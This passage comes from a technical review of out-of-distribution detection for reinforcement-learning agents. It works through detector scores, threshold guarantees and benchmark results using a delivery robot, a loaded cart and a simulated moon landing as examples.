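Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers, whose answer to one image has no effect on the next. A policy, however, partly determines its own inputs. If a small fault makes the grocery robot steer too far left, its next sensor readings come from a position further left, and it can soon end up in places it never visited in training. A good policy may instead correct for the fault so well that the robot stays in familiar states, and a detector that checks only states will then miss the fault.

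The developers of a classifier can define the unknown as any class missing from the training labels, such as zebras for a model trained on cats and dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy has no such labels, because several different actions can be equally good in the same state.

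Faults can also enter at several points between the policy and its surroundings. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe a framework for testing detectors on faults of four broad kinds:

- **Observations:** readings become noisy, drop to zero or lose their usual relation to each other.
- **Actions:** an actuator sticks and repeats an old command while the policy issues new ones.
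- **Dynamics:** movements become larger than in training, either at once, gradually over 200 steps, or only after one particular action.
- **Timing:** the detector receives states from up to ten steps earlier.

Testers can add noise to a recording afterwards, but they have to simulate a stuck actuator during the run, because the fault changes where the machine goes. In both cases the log contains the action the policy commanded, which may not be what the motors did. A detector can look for this mismatch by comparing the command with its result.

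### What counts as out of distribution

Researchers disagree about what OOD means for a policy. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) divides anomalies by what they change. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on the robot's camera, changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Wet leaves do this, because the same braking command produces a longer slide. The paper calls detecting either kind "generalized out-of-distribution detection".

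Haider and colleagues (2023) use "OOD" only for severe semantic changes. They do not expect an alarm when a change is too small to affect the policy's performance. This suits a safety monitor, since a robot should not stop because its load is 1% heavier. But it makes the definition depend on the policy, so the same gust of wind could be OOD for one version of the policy and not for the next.

Neither definition covers states that exist in the simulator but that the policy rarely visited during training. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. It defines a transition as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability in service differs from its probability in training, and distinguishes two types. In state-based OOD, the policy reaches a state that has too little training data or whose outcomes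 are inherently unpredictable. In environment-based OOD, the dynamics have changed.

Their formal condition is harder to apply than this description. It compares the state $s_2$ that follows $s_1$ with the average next state in training:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))}[s]\neq s_2\right)>\delta$$

Here $T_t$ is the transition distribution in training, $\Pi$ is the policy and $\delta$ is a tolerance. For continuous quantities such as position, a new state almost never equals the average exactly, so the condition would almost always hold. In practice, the detector replaces the inequality with a measure of error. The condition also counts ordinary randomness as OOD. If pedestrians step left or right equally often, and training included thousands of both, the outcome still regularly differs from the average even though the probabilities haven't changed since training.

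Papers also define these terms differently. Hodge and colleagues define a sensory shift by transitions whose probability has changed since development, which is close to what Nasvytis and colleagues call semantic. Anyone who claims in a safety case that "sensory shifts" are detected therefore needs to specify which definition they are using.

In a later paper, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trace unknown situations to three causes: the environment changed after training, the policy explored too little of it, or the model failed to learn from what it met. Developers could in principle discover the last two before release. On the strictest definition, every state, transition or episode absent from training is unknown. That allows firm claims about behaviour in the known cases, but it leaves almost nothing known, because a robot never repeats a trip exactly.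 Haider and colleagues therefore consider seven ways to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to training:

| Basis of comparison | Situations are similar if | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | Their readings are close | Ignores order and dynamics |
| Trajectories | They are close at every step | A path of the same shape but further away counts as less similar than a nearby path of another shape |
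| Process | A model of the training environment predicts both | A full model is usually out of reach |
| Context | Parameters such as friction match | Does not capture the meaning of a change |
| Meaning | They involve the same kinds of thing | No general measure exists |
| Reward | They lead to similar future reward | Reward is usually unavailable in service |
| Task | The job is the same | Picking up a box and throwing it differ even if the surroundings do not |

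The choice depends on which hazards matter. A robot on wet leaves can pass through ordinary positions and speeds, so its developers would need a comparison based on the process. The six scores below cover only the first few rows of the table, because those are the easiest to calculate during operation.

### Scores based on states

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings $x_t$ lies from the training average $\mu$, relative to the usual spread:

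$$z_t=(x_t-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the readings vary and how they vary together, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the robot measures slope and motor current, which have a correlation of 0.9 because climbing takes power. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score is about 1. If the slope is one standard deviation above average and the current is one below, the score is 20. Neither reading is unusual alone, but the second score is high because the robot is using too little power for the slope.

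The Mahalanobis score treats the training data as a single oval cloud around the average. If a robot always drives around the outside of a building, its average position is inside the building, so the score for its position would be zero at a place it has never been.

A kernel density estimate avoids this problem by placing a small bump $K$ on each of the $n$ training points and adding up the bumps:

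$$z_t=-\log\bigl(\hat p(x_t)+\epsilon\bigr),\qquad \hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n\,w^{d}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\left(\frac{x-x_j}{w}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the width of the bumps, $d$ is the number of readings, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The inside of the building now has a low density and a high score. The estimate gets worse as $d$ grows, because in many dimensions almost every new point is far from all the recorded ones. With 48 range sensors, developers would first have to compress the readings.

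Low density also shows only that a state is rare. In two of the robot-control tasks that Haider and colleagues studied in 2023, the robot moves briefly into position and then stays there. Density-based detectors gave this normal opening movement a higher anomaly score than the later fault.

### A heavier load

Both scores can miss a fault entirely if the states themselves are ordinary. Consider a cart on a straight track, where $s$ is its position in metres and $a$ is the distance the policy tells it to move. In training,

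$$s'=s+a+\text{noise}$$

where $s'$ is the next position and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. In service, somebody puts a heavier load on the cart, and it moves only half as far as commanded:

$$s'=s+0.5a+\text{noise}$$

If the policy commands a move of one metre, the model from training predicts an advance of one metre, but the cart advances only about half a metre. The error of 0.5 metres is five standard deviations. If the policy commands no move, the two equations are identical and the expected error is zero. A detector that checks only position would miss this change in dynamics, because the cart still passes through positions it often occupied in training and the policy issues more commands to reach its destination.

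The remedy can be as simple as changing the inputs. If the Mahalanobis distance uses the triple $(s,a,s')$, it equals the distance of $(s,a)$ plus

$$\left(\frac{s'-s-a}{0.1}\right)^2$$

At $a=1$, the heavier load therefore adds about 25 to the score. This works because a covariance matrix can represent the cart's linear dynamics. A walking robot or a wheel on gravel needs a more flexible model.

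Even a clear error does not identify the fault. A position sensor that registers only half of each movement would produce nearly the same log as the heavier load, but the two might need different responses. A heavily loaded cart may need longer to stop, while a cart with a bad sensor is further along the track than its readings indicate.

### Scores based on learned dynamics

To handle complicated dynamics, developers can train several neural networks to predict the next state. Each network starts from different random values and learns from a different resample of the data. The ensemble disagreement is the spread of their $M$ predictions $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ around the average prediction $\bar s_{t+1}$:

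$$z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

The networks in an ensemble tend to agree in familiar conditions, where they have learned from similar examples. Where data are scarce, their predictions depend more on how each network extrapolates. A monitor needs only the current state and the proposed action to calculate this disagreement, so it can do so before the machine moves. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) based an early detector for reinforcement learning on the related idea that a model's uncertainty from lack of data is lower in situations it was trained on.

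For the same reason, disagreement cannot reveal the heavier load. All the networks learned that a command of one metre moves the cart one metre, so they agree on this prediction, and the formula for disagreement does not use the actual result. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer in unfamiliar states. Haider and colleagues suspected this had happened in their 2023 tests, where disagreement was a weaker score than prediction error.

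Their own detector, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), compares predictions with what happens. Each of its five networks outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, so it can represent noise as well as a best guess. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and keeps the distance from the closest one to the observed state:

$$z_t=\min_{b,k}\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

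Here $b$ numbers the networks and $k$ the samples. A transition counts as normal if at least one of the 1,000 samples is close to it, which reduces false alarms in noisy conditions. In the cart example, with perfectly trained networks, the lowest of the 1,000 samples would typically fall about 3.2 standard deviations below the predicted position. The loaded cart ends up five standard deviations below it, about 0.18 metres from the nearest sample. On a normal move, this gap is typically under a millimetre. With enough samples, one would land close to the abnormal position too, so the detector's sensitivity depends on the number of samples.

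PEDM can detect a sticking actuator, a slippery surface or a sudden sensor fault, but only after the affected transition. It can also miss an unfamiliar state in which the usual dynamics still apply. For example, a robot that drives into an empty car park may move as predicted, even though the policy has no experience of car parks.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) add that a large prediction error is ambiguous, because some normal transitions are hard to predict. They tried to cancel out this difficulty with a second model that predicts the old state from the new one. This gave no clear benefit over the forward model alone, which they recommend. Measuring each score against the normal score at the same time step did help, as did averaging over the last 20 steps. But the correction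 by time step suits tasks with a regular timetable, such as a simulated moon landing. It suits grocery delivery less well, because step 300 could be a kerb on one trip and open pavement on the next.

A conditional autoencoder offers another way to learn the dynamics. Prashant and colleagues train an ensemble of networks that each compress the next state into a short code and then rebuild it, with the current state as additional information. The score of network $i$ is its reconstruction error:

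$$r_i=\left\|s_{t+1}-D_i\bigl(E_i(s_{t+1},s_t),\,s_t\bigr)\right\|^2$$

where $E_i$ is the encoder and $D_i$ the decoder. The networks rebuild common transitions well because they had many examples of them. A high error can therefore come from changed dynamics or from a state that training rarely included, such as the car park. Prashant and colleagues regard this as an advantage over models that only predict the next state.

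The autoencoder can miss abnormal states because its encoder receives the same state that the decoder has to rebuild. If the code is detailed enough, the network can reproduce an abnormal state almost as well as a normal one. The autoencoder also does not receive the action. This matters little while a fixed policy chooses the same action in the same state, but it means the detector cannot check directly whether the machine carried out a command.

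### Changes that build up or arrive late

A fault can also be too small to show in any single transition. If the policy moves the loaded cart in steps of 0.2 metres, each step falls short by 0.1 metres, which is just one standard deviation. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds such errors up:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is a small allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero. For the cart, let $e_t$ be the shortfall in standard deviations, with $\nu=0$ and $k=0.5$. The sum then tends to fall by 0.5 per step in normal operation and to rise by 0.5 per step under the heavier load.

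The threshold then sets a trade-off between delay and false alarms. Assuming independent, normally distributed errors, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold | Steps to detect the load | Steps between false alarms | At ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 940 | Delay of 1 second, false alarm every 94 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 141,000 | Delay of 2 seconds, false alarm every 4 hours |

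CUSUM suits faults that persist. A brief fault, such as one skid on a wet drain cover, may end before the sum reaches the threshold. The one-sided version in the formula detects only shortfalls, so the developers would need a second sum to detect a cart that moves too far.

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that detectors which score one step at a time are poorly suited to errors that persist or repeat. A smudged lens, for example, distorts successive images in the same way, unlike random noise. They simulate this with noise whose value depends on its previous value:

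$$Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

With $\phi=0$, the noise is independent from step to step, and with $\phi=0.95$ it drifts slowly. If its overall size stays the same, each reading can look ordinary, and the fault is detectable only from the order of the readings. The detector DEXTER calculates many statistics from a stretch of readings, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a case as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. A variant adds CUSUM to raise alarms sooner.

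Timing faults are hard to detect because every delayed reading is a real earlier state. Suppose the cart has its normal load but the log shows its position three steps late. While the policy commands the same move at every step, the delayed positions advance by the expected amount and the prediction error stays low. When the command changes from one metre to zero, the logged position keeps advancing for three more steps, and each error is about ten standard deviations. A conditional autoencoder that isn't given the action would detect only the jump at the start of the delay, because every later pair of states is a real pair from normal operation.

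The table applies the scores to these examples, with the Mahalanobis distance and density calculated from states alone.

| Score | Heavier load, ordinary positions | Unfamiliar place, usual dynamics | Delay in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | If the place is far from the average | No |
| Density estimate | No | Yes, with few dimensions | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | Usually | Rarely |
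| Prediction error (PEDM) | If the command is large | Only if the model predicts badly there | When the command changes |
| CUSUM of prediction errors | Also for small commands, after some steps | Only if the model predicts badly there | If enough errors add up |
| Conditional autoencoder | If it rebuilds the new state badly | Usually | Only at the start |

Combining detectors would cover more of the table, but each additional detector also brings its own false alarms.

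### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Developers usually have to choose a threshold without examples of the faults they want to detect. PEDM uses the highest score from a set of normal transitions held back from training as its threshold. A larger set is likely to contain a higher maximum, which would make the detector less sensitive.

Conformal prediction gives a more exact rule, which works like the threshold in DLR's method for deriving an ODD from records. For $n$ held-back normal scores in ascending order and an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

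$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha=1\%$, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The rule works with any score, even a bad one, as long as the next normal score is equally likely to fall at any rank. Like the ODD threshold, it limits only one kind of error, in this case false alarms, because the calibration data contain no faults.

Prashant and colleagues claim the opposite guarantee, that their detector flags at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of OOD transitions, where the user chooses $\delta$. They set the cut-off at the $\delta$-quantile of the reconstruction errors recorded in the training environment. In service, the detector raises an alarm if none of its autoencoders has an error below the cut-off.

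With $\delta=5\%$, about 95% of normal errors lie above the cut-off, so a detector with one autoencoder would raise an alarm on about 95% of normal transitions. To conclude that it also flags 95% of OOD transitions, one has to assume that their errors are at least as large as those of normal transitions. This is often plausible, but the calibration cannot confirm it, and it would be false for a network that reconstructs abnormal states well. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is of little use, because an alarm that goes off at random on 95% of steps would also satisfy it.

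Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use five autoencoders to reduce false positives. The detector raises an alarm only when all five errors reach the cut-off. If the errors were independent, it would still raise an alarm on $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of normal transitions. Requiring all five also makes the detector more likely to miss a fault. If errors on OOD transitions are only known to be at least as large as those on normal transitions, the guaranteed detection rate falls from 95% to $1-5\times0.05=75\%$.

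To limit false alarms to 5% with one autoencoder, the developers would have to set $\delta$ to 95%, which would make the claimed detection rate only 5%. The detector may do far better in practice. Prashant and colleagues report its performance as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold, so these results do not test the guarantee.

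The ordinary conformal limit on false alarms holds only if the policy stays the same after calibration and normal operation in service resembles normal operation during calibration. Successive steps are also too alike to count as separate evidence. For example, 999 steps at ten per second cover only about 100 seconds, perhaps all on one dry pavement.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step would also be useless for the grocery robot, which would have about 120 false alarms on a 20-minute trip. It is better to take the highest score from each of 999 normal trips and set the threshold at the 990th-lowest of these scores. If future normal trips resemble the recorded ones, at most 1% of them will have a false alarm. This limit is an average over all trips, so most of the false alarms could still occur on gravel, where customers would get much worse service.

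### Why no detector can promise to catch everything

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether better training could remove the need for assumptions about faults. They used probably approximately correct learning theory, which studies when a learner can get close to the best available rule with enough examples. Their learner sees examples of known classes, then must classify new cases from those classes and reject everything else. They count OOD detection as learnable in a set of possible worlds if a single learning method approaches the best available rule in all of them.

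When normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can follow any distribution, no method can always learn the best available detection rule from normal examples alone, unless the available rules all agree on what to reject. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves this with a single input that can be either normal or OOD. One rule accepts the input and another rejects it. Which rule is better depends on how often each case occurs in service. The training data contain only normal examples and are identical either way, so collecting more normal examples would not show which rule to choose.

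For the cart, a command not to move is such an input, because a normal cart and an overloaded one then produce the same transitions. No amount of data from the normal cart will help the detector tell them apart. It has to wait for a larger command, and by then it may be too late to avoid a hazard.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning to detect OOD inputs can be impossible even if they never overlap with normal inputs. Suppose normal readings can take any value between 0 and 1 except one, and that value always signals a fault. After a million normal readings, infinitely many values have still not appeared, and the data don't indicate which of them is the fault. Real faults are seldom this well hidden, but a developer who relies on that is making an assumption about faults.

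These theorems do not show that detectors are useless, and Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which OOD detection is learnable in some practical settings. The theory concerns classifiers with independent examples, so it does not transfer directly to controllers, whose detectors can gather evidence over many steps. But the argument about identical training data applies to any detector that learns only from normal operation. Such a detector could still catch every unknown by raising an alarm at every step, but then the robot could never operate.

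Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some failures. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated one for image classifiers by using the known labels. In most tests, the simulated detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar kinds of images.

A safety case therefore needs a narrower claim than "the monitor detects unknown conditions". For the cart, the developers could claim that the monitor detects a halved response to commands within three seconds if the commands average at least 0.2 metres, and that it gives at most one false alarm per shift. They could test each part of this claim. They would also have to argue separately that other faults are rare, harmless or covered by something else, such as a speed limit that works without the monitor.

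## Experiments on detectors and run-time monitors

Researchers usually test a detector in simulation. They train a policy, inject a known fault partway through a run and record how the anomaly score changes. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro described an early version of this test in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They corrupted the policy's observations or changed physical parameters such as gravity. In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench, which includes harder faults such as stuck actuators and delayed readings.

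### Nine faults in a simulated moon landing

Mittag and colleagues demonstrated the benchmark on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft. At each step, the policy receives eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. The team fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps, then recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it.

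Six of the detectors use scores already described, such as the Mahalanobis distance and PEDM's prediction error. Another calculates statistics such as averages and trends over a window of recent steps. The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly similar stretches of flight drift apart. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
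|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Stuck actuator | Density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
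| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Larger movements after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

The best detectors recognised corrupted readings almost perfectly, but changes in how the spacecraft moves were harder to detect. The fault that was hardest to detect enlarged movements only on steps when the policy commanded the main engine, so much of the flight stayed normal. A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor operating point. For the stuck actuator, the AUROC was 0.919, but a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal steps would also raise an alarm on half of the normal ones.

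These results depend heavily on the size of the fault. The "larger movements" fault multiplies each movement by 2.2. When Mittag and colleagues reduced the multiplier to 1.15, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608. A safety case that includes a detection rate therefore also needs to include the size of the injected fault.

PEDM had the best average AUROC over the nine faults, at 0.874, but took an average of 271.9 of the 334 possible steps to raise an alarm. A flight without an alarm counts as 334 steps, so this average includes missed faults as well as late alarms. The delay comes from PEDM's cautious threshold, which is the highest calibration score. Many abnormal scores exceed normal scores from the same moment of flight but stay below this threshold. A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but also more false ones.

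The detector based on window statistics had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, and an average delay of only 49.2 steps. But a short delay can be misleading. CUSUM had the shortest delay on the hardest fault, 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470. Its scores were no higher with the fault than without it, so its alarms were probably not a response to the fault.

### Normal flights that look abnormal

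Anomaly scores can change over a normal flight, for example as the spacecraft approaches the ground. If AUROC is calculated by comparing scores after the fault with scores from earlier in the same flight, a detector whose scores always rise towards the end would appear to detect any fault that begins partway through.

Mittag and colleagues checked for this by treating normal flights as if a fault had begun at step 166. The Lyapunov detector reached an AUROC of 0.812 on this imaginary fault, and five other detectors, including PEDM, reached between 0.64 and 0.68. The density estimate's AUROC was 0.376, below chance, so its scores tended to fall during a flight and could hide a real fault.

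They remedy this with a matched-time control, repeating each flight from the same random seed without the fault and comparing the two flights at the same step. A score at step 300 of the faulty flight, for example, counts as evidence only if it exceeds the scores of normal flights at that step. With this control, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

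The control removes the effect of time but not of place. A stuck engine changes the spacecraft's path, so by step 300 the two flights may be far apart. Mittag and colleagues include this effect deliberately, because a real fault would have it too. They caution that the density estimate's success with the stuck actuator shows only that the flight path was unusual and does not identify the actuator as the cause. Developers also cannot use this control in service, where a robot has no matching fault-free run for comparison.

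All these figures come from one trained policy in one small simulation. Training the policy again could produce different flights, and a detector that works on eight readings may fail on camera images. The detectors scored each flight after it ended, so the experiment did not test whether an alarm could have prevented a crash.

### How many alarms are real

PEDM had the lowest average false-alarm rate at 95% detection, 37.8%. Suppose a detector with these rates runs on the grocery robot, and one step in 1,000 is abnormal. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

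$$P(\text{abnormal}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.378\times0.999}\approx 0.25\%$$

In 100,000 steps of service, 100 of them abnormal, the detector would flag 95 of the abnormal steps and about 37,800 normal ones. The benchmark uses equal numbers of normal and abnormal steps, and with that mix about 72% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The share of real alarms is lower in service only because abnormal steps are rarer there.

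The absence of an alarm from this detector is more informative than an alarm. An alarm raises the probability that a step is abnormal from one in 1,000 to about one in 400, while no alarm lowers it to about one in 12,400. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, with no drop in the detection rate, for half of the alarms to be real.

Requiring several alarms in a row would help much less than it would if successive scores were independent, because those scores are closely related. If gravel produces a false alarm at one step, it will probably produce one at each of the next nine. With independent scores, requiring ten alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to $0.378^{10}$, or about 0.006%, and the detection rate to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. About 91% of the remaining alarms would then be real, but they would be delayed by a second for a robot that takes ten steps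 per second.

The 37.8%, an average over the nine faults, is also optimistic because Mittag and colleagues chose the thresholds from the scores of the faulty flights. Developers who do not know which fault will occur cannot choose thresholds this way.

### Rankings that change with the test

In a follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments, including simulated walking robots and an arcade game, with ten separately trained policies per environment. They fixed the size of each fault without using any detector's results. Their own detector, which compares forward and backward predictions of each transition, had an average AUROC of 0.958 and a false-alarm rate of 12.8% at 95% detection. At that setting, if one step in 1,000 is abnormal, about 0.7% of its alarms would be correct.

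The follow-up removes the main weakness of the LunarLander study, but its average covers only the four kinds of fault that qualified in every environment, so it is not directly comparable with the average over nine faults. The follow-up also shows how much a weak test can exaggerate an improvement. In a pilot with one policy and no matched-time control, giving the detector access to the action appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With the control and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Averaging the scores over 20 steps raised AUROC more, by about 0.04 for faults of medium size.

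Prashant and colleagues tested their conditional autoencoders on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes per task. Half of the episodes used the training environment, a quarter added random disturbances to the policy's actions, and the rest changed parameters such as gravity, mass or wind. Averaged over both kinds of change, the autoencoders' AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.814 across the tasks, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. But DEXTER, which uses statistics from a stretch of readings, did better than the autoencoders on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks.

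The random parameter values may make all of these detectors look worse than they are. The pendulum task, for example, used a gravity of 10 in training and random values between 0.1 and 50 in testing. A test with a gravity of 10.1 would count as out of distribution, although the pendulum would swing almost exactly as it did in training. Failing to detect such a change would lower a detector's AUROC without reducing safety.

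Prashant and colleagues also tested whether their detector could identify states that the policy had rarely visited in training, such as very high speeds. Its AUROC was higher here, ranging from 0.771 to 0.936. A detector based on the policy's uncertainty did almost as well on most tasks and slightly better on the pendulum, at 0.823 against 0.797. Rare states may therefore be easier to detect than changes in the environment, at least when the testers choose states that are clearly common or clearly rare.

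Much simpler detectors can also work. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics for each reading over a ten-step window: the average, and the similarity of the latest value to the others. DEXTER uses 794 statistics for each reading. DEEDEE took about two seconds to train on 45 episodes, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. DEEDEE's results depend strongly on the fault, as the table shows.

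| Study | Task and fault | PEDM's AUROC | Another detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittag and colleagues | Moon landing, nine faults | 0.874 | Window statistics, 0.839 |
| Prashant and colleagues | Moon landing, changed parameters and disturbed actions | 0.648 | Conditional autoencoder, 0.762 |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Pole balanced on a cart, medium sensor noise that drifts | 0.60 | DEEDEE, 0.96 |
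| Aljaafari and colleagues | Robot arm, severe noise in its actions | 0.99 | DEEDEE, 0.65 |

PEDM beat DEEDEE by a wide margin on four of the five severe faults in the Reacher robot-arm task. Aljaafari and colleagues state that DEEDEE outperformed PEDM in all twelve tests with drifting sensor noise, but in one of them PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. They also compare scores from before and after the fault in the same episode, without a matched-time control, so normal changes during an episode may have raised or lowered the reported results.

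A developer therefore cannot pick a detector from a published ranking and assume it will work on another machine. The grocery robot's developers would have to run tests with their own policy and inject the faults that matter to them, such as slippery ground and worn tyres. Such tests would still reveal nothing about faults the developers did not think to inject.

### Harmless and unsafe departures

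A robot that stops for every unfamiliar condition will often stop unnecessarily. Haider and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that an unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision. Earlier studies had shown that detectors can recognise changes in the environment, but had not examined how this detection affects the safety of the whole system.

Haider and colleagues compared several detectors under different definitions of "unknown", considering safety as well as detection. They found that harmless out-of-distribution events are difficult to separate in practice from potentially unsafe ones, and that standard evaluation methods can lead to misleading conclusions, depending on which definition is used.

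An invented test of the grocery robot shows how the definition can reverse a verdict. The robot makes 100 trips in normal conditions and 100 in changed conditions. Without a monitor, it would hit somebody on 20 of the trips in changed conditions. The developers record which trips set off each of two detectors.

| Kind of trip | Number | Alarms from detector A | Alarms from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
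| Normal conditions | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Changed conditions, safe trip | 80 | 76 | 8 |
| Changed conditions, collision | 20 | 17 | 19 |

If "unknown" means any change in conditions, detector A catches 93% of the unknown trips and detector B catches 27%, both with a 2% false-alarm rate. If it means a change that leads to a collision, detector A catches 85% with 43% false alarms, while detector B catches 95% with 6%. A benchmark that labels every changed trip as abnormal would rank detector A higher, although detector B would prevent more collisions and interrupt far fewer deliveries.

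Aljaafari and colleagues' results suggest that real detectors can resemble detector A. They set their noise levels by how much the noise reduced the reward, a measure of how well the policy does its task. On the cart, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.90 for noise that reduced the reward by 1% and 0.93 for noise that halved it. A threshold low enough to catch most of the damaging noise would therefore probably also trigger on much of the nearly harmless noise. Reward is only a rough substitute for safety, but the robot's developers would have the same difficulty distinguishing a lens with light drizzle on it from one too obscured to show a pedestrian.

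Researchers could instead label test trips by outcome, running each trip once with the monitor and fallback switched off and once with them on. They would then compare injuries and near misses between the two runs and count the deliveries that the monitor interrupts. This requires a simulator that reproduces collisions realistically, and the results apply only to the policy under test. A retrained policy might cope with a condition that used to cause collisions, making some previously useful alarms unnecessary.

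### Monitors that check the ODD

A monitor does not need an anomaly score for conditions that can be measured directly. It compares a temperature reading, a rain gauge reading or a position on a map with the limits in the ODD. An alarm from such a monitor is also easier to act on, because it shows which limit the robot has crossed.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine ODD checks with a risk analysis, using a car that parks itself as their example. They first work out which conditions each of the car's abilities depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on weather, the angle of the sun and the amount of light. They then trace the events that lead to each hazard and give every relevant condition a measurable range, such as at least 0.77 centimetres of rain per hour for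 heavy rain.

A Bayesian network connects these conditions with evidence about the training data, the model and the tests. Experts supply the initial probabilities. During operation, the monitor enters the current conditions and calculates how much confidence the evidence still supports. Because the output is graded, a car could slow down as confidence falls and stop only when it becomes very low.

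The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are. Suppose the grocery robot's obstacle detector succeeds 99% of the time in dry weather and 90% of the time in heavy rain. If the rain sensor fails and always reports dry weather, the network will output 99% in a downpour. The measure of training data has a similar weakness. It divides the number of relevant scenarios in the data by the total number of samples, so a dataset of 1,000 nearly identical images from one rainy afternoon would get the maximum score for rain.

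Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees, which learn simple if-then rules, to adjust the ODD's limits from simulated drives. People need to check these rules because they can conflict, as two do in the paper's example. For one range of light, fog and sun angle, a rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another rule places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it, up to a certain rainfall. A car driving at 60 km/h in those conditions without rain satisfies both rules, so it is both inside and outside its ODD. The software is a proof of concept, and judging its value for safety requires testing how often it misses a departure from the ODD and how quickly it responds.

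Measurement error complicates even a simple map check. Suppose the robot's position error near Depot Lane has a standard deviation of three metres, and the monitor raises an alarm when the measured position is within five metres of the lane. If the errors are normally distributed, the monitor would miss a robot at the edge of the lane about 5% of the time. A margin of nine metres would reduce this to about 0.1% but would close more of the neighbouring pavement to the robot. Checking the position ten times a second hardly helps, because tall buildings can distort a satellite signal in the same way for minutes.

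An ODD monitor also cannot respond to conditions it does not measure, such as the fog in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues. Adding a detector that processes the camera images would fill this gap, but the combined system would also have the detector's false alarms.

### Whether the fallback can finish in time

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the fallback can finish before the harm occurs:

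$$t_{\text{detection}}+t_{\text{fallback}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

The detection delay starts when conditions become abnormal. The fallback time includes both switching controllers and completing the manoeuvre. The time to harm depends on where people are and how the machine is moving, so it can change from one second to the next.

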